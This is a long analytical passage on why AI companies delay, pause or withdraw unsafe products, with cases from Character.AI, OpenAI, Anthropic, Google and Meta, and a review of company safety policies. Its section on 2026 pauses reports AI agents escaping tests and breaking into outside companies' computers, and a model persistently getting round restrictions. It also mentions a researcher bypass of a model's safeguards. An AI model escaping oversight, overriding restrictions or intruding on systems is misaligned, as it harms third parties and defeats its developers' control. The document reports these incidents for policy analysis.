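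Pressure from governments had increased more recently. Andy Burrows, head of the Molly Rose Foundation, a British online safety charity, told the BBC that Character.AI appeared to be acting "before regulators make them" (*Character.ai to ban teens from talking to its AI chatbots*). This fits the company's own mention of regulators. Anand also told Metz, a Bloomberg reporter, that the company would have made the change eventually anyway, but this can't be checked.

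The company may also have delayed because it had nothing else to offer teenagers. Anand said it had spent almost seven months building the video and storytelling features it hoped would keep them. If so, it was waiting for its own replacement product rather than for a rival to leave, but nobody at Character.AI has said that it postponed the decision for this reason.

Teenagers' attachment affected how Character.AI withdrew. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families, welcomed the decision but criticised the company for not addressing the psychological effect of suddenly cutting off young people who had become dependent on its chatbots. KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* reports that an AI safety expert asked California's public health department to warn parents to watch for signs of distress. The falling daily limit may have helped a little, but it lasted less than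 four weeks.

### What competitors did

Anand knew that some teenagers might move to competitors. He told TechCrunch that they could have open-ended conversations with OpenAI's chatbot instead, and that he hoped Character.AI's decision would set a standard for the industry. He told TIME it would be "really sad" if users ended up on platforms that took less responsibility.

| Company | Measures for teenagers | Date |
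|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | Ended open-ended chat | Announced 29 October 2025, complete by 25 November |
| Meta | Announced that parents would be able to block its AI characters | 17 October 2025 |
| Meta | Announced a suspension of access to its AI characters | 23 January 2026 |
| OpenAI | Kept open-ended chat, but added alerts for parents and a system to estimate users' ages | By January 2026 |

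In February 2026, Anand said that companies can't use competitors' inaction as an excuse for doing nothing. ThePrint's *AI safety can’t be an afterthought. It must be built into platforms* (2026) also quotes his claim that "Meta followed suit". The order of events fits this claim, since Meta suspended teenagers' access to its characters worldwide about three months after Character.AI's announcement.

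Meta gave a different reason. A spokesperson told The Verge (2026) that the company was building a new version of its characters and didn't want to develop parental controls twice. Meta had announced those controls 12 days before Character.AI's decision, so it was already working on the problem. Storyboard18's *No more AI friends as Meta blocks teen access to AI characters* points out that Meta was also preparing for trials over harm to children in Los Angeles and New Mexico. Character.AI's example may have made Meta's position harder to defend, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

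Meta also gave up less than Character.AI. It called its decision a pause until the new characters were ready, and Fortune (2025) had reported that teenagers would keep access to its general AI assistant even if their parents blocked the characters. Character.AI's ban might not be permanent either, since Anand told TIME that he expected to bring text chat back for minors once the technology was safer.

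A firm in a war of attrition would have stayed in the market after Character.AI left and taken on the teenagers who needed another chatbot. If Meta followed Character.AI out, it did the opposite. OpenAI stayed, but it offered ChatGPT to people of all ages for many purposes, and there is no sign that it was waiting for Character.AI to leave.

### An inquiry into seven companies and a law for all of them

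The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, was already investigating how chatbots affect children. Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, reports that the inquiry covered seven companies. Metz names Character.AI, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Snap and Elon Musk's xAI among them.

Each company learns from an inquiry like this that the regulator is also examining its competitors, so a company that keeps its product on the market can't count on escaping attention. The inquiry doesn't oblige any company to withdraw a product, but it makes later legal action more likely for all of them, so staying becomes riskier whatever the others do. Character.AI didn't name the FTC when it mentioned regulators' questions, but it may well have meant this inquiry.

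California went further in October 2025, when it became the first state to regulate companion chatbots. Its law sets safety standards and holds companies accountable if their chatbots fail to meet them. All companion services in the state therefore had to meet the same standards, which put careful companies at less of a disadvantage. But TechCrunch noted that Character.AI ended open-ended chat before regulators had forced it to, so the law doesn't directly explain that decision.

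On 28 October, the day before Character.AI's announcement, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal said they would introduce a bill to ban AI companions for minors. Anand welcomed it. A company that has already given up its young users has a commercial reason to support a law that makes its rivals do the same. Microsoft had a similar reason when it asked Congress to regulate facial recognition. This doesn't make the argument for the law wrong, and the bill would have addressed the movement of users that worried Anand.

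### Rivals or attachment

Neither company was clearly waiting for a rival to withdraw. Character.AI withdrew first, while ChatGPT and Meta's characters were still available to teenagers. OpenAI retired GPT-4o though no competitor had made a comparable withdrawal. Competition could still have delayed both decisions if the companies feared losing users to rivals.

User attachment complicates this, because someone who loves one chatbot may not want another. Suppose a company withdraws a chatbot from 100 subscribers who each pay $20 a month, and offers them a safer model instead. If the company had no rivals, the customers who would otherwise have switched to a competitor's chatbot would accept the safer model.

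| | Useful tool | Beloved companion |
|---|---|---|
| Customers who accept the safer model | 30 | 30 |
| Customers who move to a rival | 60 | 20 |
| Customers who stop paying for any chatbot | 10 | 50 |
| Company's monthly loss | $1,400 | $1,400 |
| Monthly loss if it had no rivals | $200 | $1,000 |

The company loses the same amount in both columns. Rivalry causes most of the loss with the tool, so a rule that removed similar tools from every company would make withdrawal much easier. The same rule for companions would leave most of the loss in place. The rival also gains much less when a companion disappears ($400 a month instead of $1,200), so it has less reason to delay its own withdrawal.

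GPT-4o seems closer to the second column. Its users demanded that particular model, and some tried to rebuild it once it was gone. User protest and the wish to keep paying subscribers are enough to explain why OpenAI brought it back in August. OpenAI's stated reason is consistent with this, though the company cited subscribers' needs, not its own revenue. Fear of losing those subscribers to Google or Anthropic may have added to the pressure, but that is an inference, as is any link to the October memo.

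Character.AI may be closer to the first column, at least in Anand's view, since he expected some teenagers to move to other platforms. Competition should have been a stronger obstacle for his company than for OpenAI. It withdrew anyway, probably because young users brought in little money while regulators and lawsuits had made them a growing liability. Its earlier delay is harder to explain, but the company had restricted the service several times and may have believed until 2025 that this was enough.

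In both cases, partial restrictions made the final withdrawal easier. OpenAI removed GPT-4o for free users in August and then put it in a submenu, while Character.AI's safeguards drove away many minors before the company ended their chats. Neither company is known to have planned this, and both left vulnerable people exposed in the meantime. But gradual restriction can help a company lower an exit barrier that it can't remove all at once.

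Users also take time to become attached to a chatbot. OpenAI reversed its April update after three days, when few people would have missed it, but failed to remove GPT-4o itself after 15 months. A company that suspects a companion chatbot is unsafe will therefore usually find it easier to withdraw it early, even though the evidence of harm is weaker then.

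## Frontier models in 2026: what was suspended, paused, shelved or kept in service

OpenAI and Character.AI each withdrew a chatbot from users who brought in little of the company's revenue. In 2026, AI companies also held back some frontier models, their most capable systems, because they or the government feared the models could help with cyberattacks or act without permission. Only one of these decisions took a working model away from the public, and the model's developer, Anthropic, had argued against withdrawing it.

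| Date | What happened | Category | What came before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June to 1 July | Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers | Suspension | A US government directive |
| July | OpenAI stopped some internal use of its frontier models | Pause | A break-in by its own agents |
| Announced 18 August | OpenAI halted some training for two weeks and held back its largest training run | Pause | The same break-in, and signs that its next model had dangerous cyber abilities |
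| Reported 31 August | Anthropic halted outside cyber tests and some training for several weeks | Pause | Break-ins by its own models |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI halted training and internal use of its most capable models | Pause | A research model that got onto the internet |
| 28 September | OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelving | Concerns among its researchers |
| 28 September | OpenAI continued to sell GPT-6 Astra | Kept in service | |
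| 30 September to 13 October | Google limited Gemini 4 Argon to testers and selected partners | Restricted release | Testing that was still under way |
| 30 November to at least January 2027 | Anthropic delayed training its next model and paused general releases of new advanced models | Pause | No incident, according to Amodei |

### Who ordered the June suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share an underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards to make it fit for general use. Mythos had fewer, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it, for defensive cybersecurity. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the release several times and that officials hadn't objected.

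On Thursday, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also contacted the administration that evening or the next morning. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the treasury secretary that he was worried about the cyber abilities of every company's frontier models, according to Fortune (2026).

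Accounts of what happened on Friday differ. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the White House adviser David Sacks as saying that the administration asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything and that officials gave it no details. Anthropic's side says that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down.

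The models were still online when that deadline passed. Anthropic received a formal directive at 5:21 p.m., and users lost access by about 10 p.m. Anthropic therefore withdrew the models in response to a legal order, after hours of informal pressure had failed.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote the directive, and President Trump personally authorised it, according to Quartz (2026). It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to "any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick didn't order Anthropic to cut off Americans, but the company couldn't check nationality quickly enough to exclude only foreigners.

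Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Semafor reported that some in the government suspected a group linked to China had already used the bypass, but it was unclear what evidence officials had, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised this with it. S&P Global (2026) reports that in July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a congressional committee that other agencies hadn't reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to.

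### Whether rival models were as dangerous

Anthropic's main objection was that rivals sold models that could do the same things. Anthropic repeated the tests in Amazon's report and found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and its own older Opus 4.8 identified the same software flaws as Fable. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable to show how an attacker could exploit one flaw. Every model Anthropic tried could do this too, including its small and cheap Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, removing Fable protected nobody from the specific danger Amazon had found.

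An administration official told Axios that other models weren't national security threats because none was as capable as Mythos. Any future model at that level would have to go through the government before release.

Both claims could be true. Anthropic itself describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Fable differs from Mythos only in its safeguards. Amazon's bypass of those safeguards had produced nothing that weaker models couldn't produce, but it might have been an early sign that somebody would soon get past them altogether. Anthropic said nobody had yet found such a general bypass, though it thought someone probably would eventually. The disagreement was therefore mostly about how much evidence of danger justifies taking a model offline.

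Some expert opinion favours Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the research. According to Anthropic, government scientists later tested Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. Neither opinion is fully independent of Anthropic, which also showed Moussouris the report.

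Anthropic objected to the standard itself, which it said would stop nearly all new releases if the government applied it to every company. This suggests that Anthropic wasn't waiting for a rival to withdraw first, and would have kept Fable online even if OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-5.5. The dispute is more like Merck's long defence of Vioxx than a war of attrition, although Merck's critics had much stronger evidence. Competition may still have influenced Anthropic's judgement, because a company that expects to lose customers by withdrawing a model has a reason to see the danger as minor.

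A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order "would have never happened" if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access. If so, a short voluntary suspension might have harmed Anthropic less than the 18-day one it got. Companies that refuse an informal request risk an order broader than the request.

In the war of attrition model, a firm can only wait for its rival to withdraw, but the companies that called the White House could also report a rival's flaws to a regulator. Such reporting could benefit the public, since rivals have the skill and motive to find flaws, but it could also encourage companies to exaggerate them. Nobody has shown that commercial rivalry motivated any of the calls in June, and Amazon stood to lose money on its investment.

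### What rivals sold, and whether customers moved

With Fable gone, GPT-5.5 became the strongest model developers could buy, according to The Next Web. During its three days on sale, Fable had beaten GPT-5.5 on every major benchmark. Anthropic's other models remained available, so customers who had lost Fable could go back to Opus 4.8 without changing supplier.

OpenAI couldn't take full advantage of its rival's absence. It launched a stronger family of models, GPT-5.6, on 26 June, but Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026) reports that only about 20 organisations got access at first because the government was controlling the release. OpenAI had complained that such government reviews weren't sustainable. The government held back both companies' best models through separate decisions rather than a common rule, and this reduced how many customers either could take from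 the other.

No good public figures show how many customers left Anthropic in June. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, quotes a report that OpenAI's annualised revenue had risen 35%, to more than $40 billion, during the quarter that began in July. The report attributes the rise to the wider launch of GPT-5.6, which came after Fable was back in service, so the rise is weak evidence of the suspension's effect.

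Willison also gives July figures from Ramp, which issues payment cards to businesses and has billing data from 70,000 of them. Opus 4.8 accounted for 28% of their spending on Anthropic's models and Sonnet 4.6 for 8.3%. Fable came third, so its share was at most 8.3%. If Fable had the same share in June and Anthropic lost all of that spending for 18 days, the loss would be about 0.4% of a year's revenue from these businesses. The actual loss was probably smaller, since many customers would have used Opus instead. Demand might have been higher in June because the model was new, but it would have to be several times higher to change the conclusion.

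Anthropic may also have needed the computing power for other models. When Fable returned, the company let subscribers use no more than half of their weekly allowance on it. Willison (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted a better idea of demand and its available computing power before promising more. OpenAI, meanwhile, was relaxing its limits. If Anthropic was short of computing power, it gave up less by taking Fable offline, for the reasons given earlier.

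The suspension may have done more damage to Anthropic's reputation abroad than to its sales in June. The British MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable when it went offline. French politicians said their country shouldn't depend on technology that a foreign government could switch off. But that fear applies to every American supplier, so it gives customers little reason to move from Anthropic to OpenAI and more reason to look for European or Chinese models.

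### What ended the suspension

The government lifted the restrictions in two stages. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos for approved organisations, but kept Fable under the same controls. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he reserved the right to change the list of organisations "at any time". Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) puts their number at around 100.

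Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable the next day. By then, it had worked with the government on a new classifier, a small AI system that screens users' requests and the model's output. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre reviewed the safeguards before the controls were lifted, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*.

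Besides making repairs, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to important new models, quick warnings about serious bypasses, and computing power for joint research. Engadget cites a *Financial Times* report that Lutnick lifted the ban on Fable because Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them proactively.

Anthropic admits that the repaired model's new classifier blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, and *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that users also complained about refusals to answer basic biology questions. Fable therefore returned with a small part of its service still withdrawn. No rival had to withdraw or repair anything first, even though Anthropic had found that other companies' models could do what had caused the alarm.

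### The pauses from July to September

In July, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) escaped from a test and broke into computers at five services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI says it immediately paused some internal use of its frontier models, including runs in which they could execute code. It adds that securing its research caused "great cost and delays".

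On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had also halted reinforcement learning, a late stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. The company said it wanted time to strengthen its research systems and monitoring, as quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI*. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, according to its own *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

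Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI said these steps weren't simply a reaction to the break-in. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* mentions a second reason, early evidence that OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of cyber ability under the company's safety rules. That evidence might have led to a pause even without the break-in. But the company stopped some internal use of its models immediately after the break-in, so the incident clearly influenced at least part of the response.

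Anthropic also paused work after incidents involving its own models. On 30 July, it disclosed that the models had broken into three organisations during security tests. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), it reported that it had halted cyber tests by outside companies and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

OpenAI's second training pause began on 20 September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company then used teams of agents to look for ways out of its research systems, repaired the weaknesses they found and resumed training on 1 October.

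Neither company made its pauses conditional on what the other did. The immediate danger in these cases came from each company's own models, and OpenAI could prevent another break-in by its agents by stopping them, whatever Anthropic did. In the simplest version of the model in *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops alone falls behind without reducing the danger it faces. These pauses are closer to the version in which each firm adds its own risk and has some reason to stop alone.

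The pauses also did little to encourage rivals to stop at the same time. OpenAI told Axios earlier in August that it was pausing some work, but by the time it described the two-week training halt on 18 August, only the largest run was still on hold. OpenAI disclosed its October restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times (*OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). A competitor that had stopped in September to match OpenAI could have stayed paused for those three weeks without knowing that OpenAI was training again.

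Outside evaluators could see more, but not everything. METR and Redwood Research, which test AI systems for dangerous behaviour, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a trial review in 2026. OpenAI told them it had repaired all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but in October the evaluators said they hadn't verified this. A rival deciding whether to trust OpenAI wouldn't find much reassurance in a pause when most of the information about its start, end and results comes from OpenAI.

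### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra and keeping GPT-6 Astra

On 28 September, during its second training pause, OpenAI said it would hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI had described the same problem in another model, which kept trying to get round restrictions that had stopped earlier models.

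Persistence is hard to remove without making the product worse, because customers want an agent that keeps working when something goes wrong. Similarly, users liked GPT-4o's warmth, but it seemed to harm some of them. OpenAI found the problem with persistence, however, before it had customers who would miss the model.

GPT-6 Astra, the version that 6.1 was meant to improve on, stayed on sale. OpenAI had started releasing it on 3 September, according to AFP's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra*. Jain's reasons applied only to 6.1. They imply that Astra was less persistent and had met OpenAI's standard, but she isn't quoted comparing the two directly.

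OpenAI had also limited public use of GPT-6 Astra. It had classed the model as Critical for cybersecurity, and Axios reported before the release that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber abilities. OpenAI could keep selling the rest of the model by restricting its most dangerous function. Outsiders can't tell from this whether GPT-6 Astra was safe enough, but the decision is consistent with OpenAI's stated standard, since a company may reasonably sell one version of a model and reject a riskier one.

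Shelving 6.1 was also cheaper than withdrawing GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI lost only the extra revenue that 6.1 would have brought in, because customers could keep using GPT-6 Astra. Withdrawing GPT-6 Astra would have left customers with an older OpenAI model or a competitor's. Since safety and profit both favoured shelving 6.1 and keeping GPT-6 Astra, the decision doesn't show which mattered more to OpenAI.

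The timing suggests outside pressure too. OpenAI made its announcement the day before technology executives met Trump in Washington and signed a voluntary safety accord. Amodei had called for slower development that same month. Google announced a restricted launch two days after OpenAI's announcement. As with facial recognition in June 2020, companies that act within days of each other may be responding to the same pressure rather than to each other.

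### What Google, Meta and xAI did

Google AI executive Koray Kavukcuoglu announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and said it was "rolling out soon" (*Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). At first, only testers, trusted partners and some government users could try it, while Google continued its tests. On 13 October, Kavukcuoglu announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. The same day, Google published an account of its safety work, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026).

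The restriction lasted two weeks, and Google had said from the start that paying developers and subscribers to its most expensive plan would be among the first to get the model. The restriction was therefore partly a safety measure and partly an ordinary staged launch. Free users still had no access to Argon after 13 October, but by then the reason was probably commercial.

Google offered Argon to software developers without waiting for OpenAI to replace its shelved model. Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users* calls the introductory price surprisingly aggressive. OpenAI's restraint may have helped Google win customers that autumn, but no published figures show this. There is also no evidence that Google delayed Argon until it knew what OpenAI would do.

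On 18 September, after questions from the *Wall Street Journal*, Google disclosed that Gemini had broken into three companies during a test in May, KTVU reports. Without those questions, Google's rivals and the public might not have learned of the break-ins for much longer. Companies will find it harder to coordinate restraint if they don't know about each other's failures, because each may think its own model is unusually dangerous.

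Meta disclosed on 5 August that its Muse model had broken into another company during a security test. Five days later, it released a different model, Muse Glimmer, for anyone to download, according to the *Hindustan Times*. A company can't recall such a model once people have downloaded it. In September, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the company had delayed another Muse model over safety and security concerns. He also implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

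xAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, according to 9to5Mac, the same month that OpenAI disclosed its first pauses. There is no evidence that those pauses affected xAI's timing, but the release shows that competitors may launch something new while a company that has paused is repairing its systems.

None of these three companies is known to have matched OpenAI's training pauses. Meta delayed a model and Google restricted one, but each gave reasons related to its own product. The companies seem to have decided separately during a bad few months for the industry, and they kept competing throughout.

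### Anthropic's delay in November

Anthropic's announcement of 30 November was different because, according to Amodei, no incident had caused it. The company postponed pre-training, the long and expensive first stage of building a model, by at least six weeks. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers who had been improving the models' abilities had already moved to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees were following them.

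Amodei didn't require rivals to delay before Anthropic did, and he said the delay would continue beyond January if Anthropic hadn't made enough progress on security by then. The delay is the best example from 2026 of a company slowing down alone without an immediate emergency, though Amodei was writing after months of break-ins across the industry.

Amodei acknowledged that smaller research projects would continue during the delay and make up for some of the lost time. Scripps News also reported that Anthropic would now wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to help develop later ones. This precaution could slow its research more than the same wait would slow a product launch, because Anthropic relies heavily on its own models for that work.

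Anthropic was also in a good position to wait. It had raised about $81 billion by selling shares to the public 11 days earlier, and it had recently updated Fable and Mythos. A company with less money or an older product might have found the same delay much harder. But the sale also gave Anthropic a reason to hurry, because its new shareholders could object to lost revenue.

Within hours, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded by proposing flexible limits on how far AI systems should be allowed to exceed human intelligence. The proposal concerned future systems and didn't require OpenAI to stop anything that day. OpenAI, Anthropic's closest rival, didn't match the delay, so if Anthropic had hoped its example would lead OpenAI to pause at once, it didn't succeed.

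### Whether these decisions disprove the waiting argument

A sceptic could cite this record against the claim that rivalry delays restraint. OpenAI halted training twice and held back a model, and Anthropic postponed its next one, although each knew the other was still competing. If the fear of losing customers were as strong as that claim assumes, neither company should have stopped first.

Most of these decisions cost little current revenue, since customers kept the products they already had, but a delay can also cost a company future sales. OpenAI's two training pauses lasted 25 days in total. Its annualised revenue rose by about $10 billion in the quarter when it released GPT-5.6 widely. If the pauses delayed a gain of the same size by 25 days, they cost OpenAI about $700 million, or nearly 2% of a year's revenue.

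If a model earns $10 billion a year, taking it offline for 25 days would lose the same $700 million, assuming its customers stopped paying and then all came back. So the immediate loss from delaying a valuable model could be as large as the loss from withdrawing one. OpenAI's phrase "great cost" and Amodei's "costly delays" also suggest that the companies lost something by holding back.

Withdrawing a product is still harder than delaying training because of the exit barriers described earlier, such as contracts and customers who may not come back. A company can also make up some of a training delay by working faster, but it can't recover sales lost while a product was offline.

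The companies also bore more of the harm in these cases than they usually do when customers misuse a product. A break-in by a company's own agent is clearly the company's fault, and it can lead to investigations, lawsuits and the loss of partners. An agent that escapes from a research system may also damage that system. A company that cared only about its profits might therefore have paused training for a few weeks. We can infer much less from these pauses about how companies would handle a product whose victims can't make them pay compensation.

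At least two AI companies slowed down for several weeks, at some cost, while competitors released new models. This is evidence against the strongest form of the waiting argument, which says that no AI company will ever slow down unless its rivals do. But every pause that had ended by December 2026 was short, and each company decided for itself when to resume. Nobody yet knows whether a company would hold back for a year while its rivals moved ahead.

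There is much less evidence on withdrawal. Fable was the only frontier model in general use that a company came under heavy pressure to withdraw, and Anthropic kept it online until the government ordered otherwise. This case only weakly supports the waiting argument, because Anthropic appears to have sincerely disputed the danger and little of its revenue was at stake. A much better test would be a company that agreed its best-selling model was unsafe while a rival sold one just as good. GPT-6 Astra does not meet that test, because OpenAI has never said that the version it sells to the public is unsafe.

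## Company policies that refer to rivals, and ways to withdraw together

AI companies have published policies on what they will do if their models become dangerous, and some let a company adjust its precautions based on what its rivals do. The policies are voluntary and mostly concern models the company hasn't released yet. But they come closest to showing in advance whether a company would withdraw an unsafe model while a competitor kept selling one.

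### OpenAI's rival clause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. If a model reaches a level called High in one of these areas, OpenAI must have strong safeguards before releasing it. But if another developer releases such a model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It also has to announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and share evidence that they are.

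The last condition keeps two companies with the same policy from lowering their safeguards in response to each other. Suppose that safeguards range from 0 to 10 and both companies are at 8. Neither can use the clause, because neither has a less careful rival. But if a third developer releases a similar model with safeguards at 2, both could drop to 3, and the least careful developer would then set the standard for everyone. The condition about overall risk might stop the two companies from dropping that far, but each would decide for itself whether it met that condition.

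Rivals can also influence OpenAI's decisions without any announcement. An internal group of OpenAI leaders advises on whether a model's safeguards are good enough for release, and each time it must consider the risk that other companies' models already pose.

The framework applies to new or updated releases. For a system already in use, OpenAI promises only to review the safeguards if there is reasonable evidence that they aren't working. The rival clause covers a whole area of ability, so it could probably weaken the safeguards on existing systems too. Most of the harms in the earlier cases, including GPT-4o's effects on vulnerable users, are outside the framework because it covers only severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

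In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, after the Hugging Face break-in, the company told Axios that it was rewriting the framework, so the clause may change.

### Anthropic's conditional promises

Anthropic once committed to keeping the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever other developers did, though it warned that it might revise this if they didn't make similar commitments. It dropped the commitment in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's promises to delay a model now depend on its competitors.

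| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a clear lead over every competitor | To delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor at the same level has strong safeguards | To match or exceed them, delaying if necessary |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
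| A competitor at the same level lacks strong safeguards | No specific promise to delay |

The first two promises apply only to a model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or that seems likely to dramatically accelerate AI progress. Fear of a rival would matter most in the situation described in the last row. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even then, and in April Anthropic (2026) clarified that it was free to pause in any circumstances. But a rival deciding whether to stop can't rely on Anthropic to pause.

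The policy requires Anthropic to publish a report every three to six months on the risks of all its public models and explain whether their benefits justify those risks. If it defends a model partly by pointing to the risks that rivals already pose, it has to compare the models, explain the benefits of keeping its own available and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. When this argument plays a major role, the chief executive can't approve the report without the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. These rules make it harder to quietly keep an unsafe model in service, but none of them specifies when Anthropic would withdraw one.

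### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Other companies have also linked their safeguards to what rivals do. In February 2025, Google DeepMind warned in its Frontier Safety Framework that whether it adopted the safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Under Meta's framework from the same month, safeguards depended on whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to cause a catastrophe. If a rival had already released an equally capable model, Meta could more easily conclude that its own model would not do so.

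xAI's policy of August 2025 was more explicit about systems in service. The company said it would temporarily shut a system down if running it would "materially and unjustifiably" increase the chance of a catastrophe. The word "unjustifiably" leaves xAI some room to argue that its rivals' systems are just as dangerous.

### The case for looking at rivals

In its defence, Anthropic argues that a lone pause could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic admits that this situation has not yet arisen. GovAI, an AI governance research group, adds in its analysis *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had become dangerous, since doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. A promise to withdraw any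 product found to be unsafe would have the same problem, because the company could keep the product by not looking hard for risks.

Customers can switch developers quickly. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the department cut its use of them. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. But Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download charts in the following days, so the refusal may also have won it some customers.

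Whether a rival's product is a good excuse for delay depends on the kind of harm. Suppose 100 criminals want to use a model for cyberattacks and strong safeguards would stop 90 of them. If 80 of those 90 can switch to an equally capable model without safeguards, the safeguards stop only 10. Suppose instead that a companion chatbot is harming 100 vulnerable users and a safer version would protect 90. Most of them aren't looking for a harmful chatbot, so perhaps only 10 would end up with a rival's, and the change would still protect 80. If the danger comes from a company's own agents breaking into other people's computers, a rival's failings hardly excuse delay.

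OpenAI's clause fits the first of these examples fairly well, because it concerns specific dangerous abilities and requires a judgement about overall risk. The same reasoning does not apply to every unsafe product.

### How each policy can cite the other

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's rival clause soon after the company announced it. The main difficulty with such clauses is that two companies can each justify being careless by presenting it as a response to the other. If each promises to be careful as long as the other is, neither breaks its promise when both are careful or when both are careless, so the promises alone don't determine which will happen.

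Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of AI, blames the companies for the situation they now use as a defence. He told Axios that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. Nobody knows whether such a law would have passed or bound developers in other countries. But Anthropic now agrees that voluntary policies aren't enough. Its preferred solution is for third parties to judge the safety arguments of all the leading developers.

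### Orders to every provider

The rest of this section considers ways to replace waiting with a joint withdrawal. They affect different parts of a company's decision.

| Measure | What it mainly changes |
|---|---|
| Order to every provider | Removes the prize of outlasting on a fixed date, while fines raise the cost of staying |
| Agreement between firms | Removes the prize, if the agreement is enforceable |
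| Conditional pledge | Increases trust that a rival will follow |
| Liability | Raises the cost of staying and reduces the prize |
| Outside evaluators | Shorten the detection lag and increase trust |

Under the European Union's AI Act, national authorities can order the company responsible for a dangerous system that breaks the rules to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. In the Act, "withdrawal" means stopping further supply, while "recall" includes disabling a system that customers already have.

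The European Commission has similar powers over general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. It can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a provider that doesn't comply up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect in August 2026, so they have almost no track record. For a company with revenue of $40 billion, the largest possible fine would be $1.2 billion, or about seven months of European revenue from a model that earns $2 billion a year there. That is probably enough to make most companies comply.

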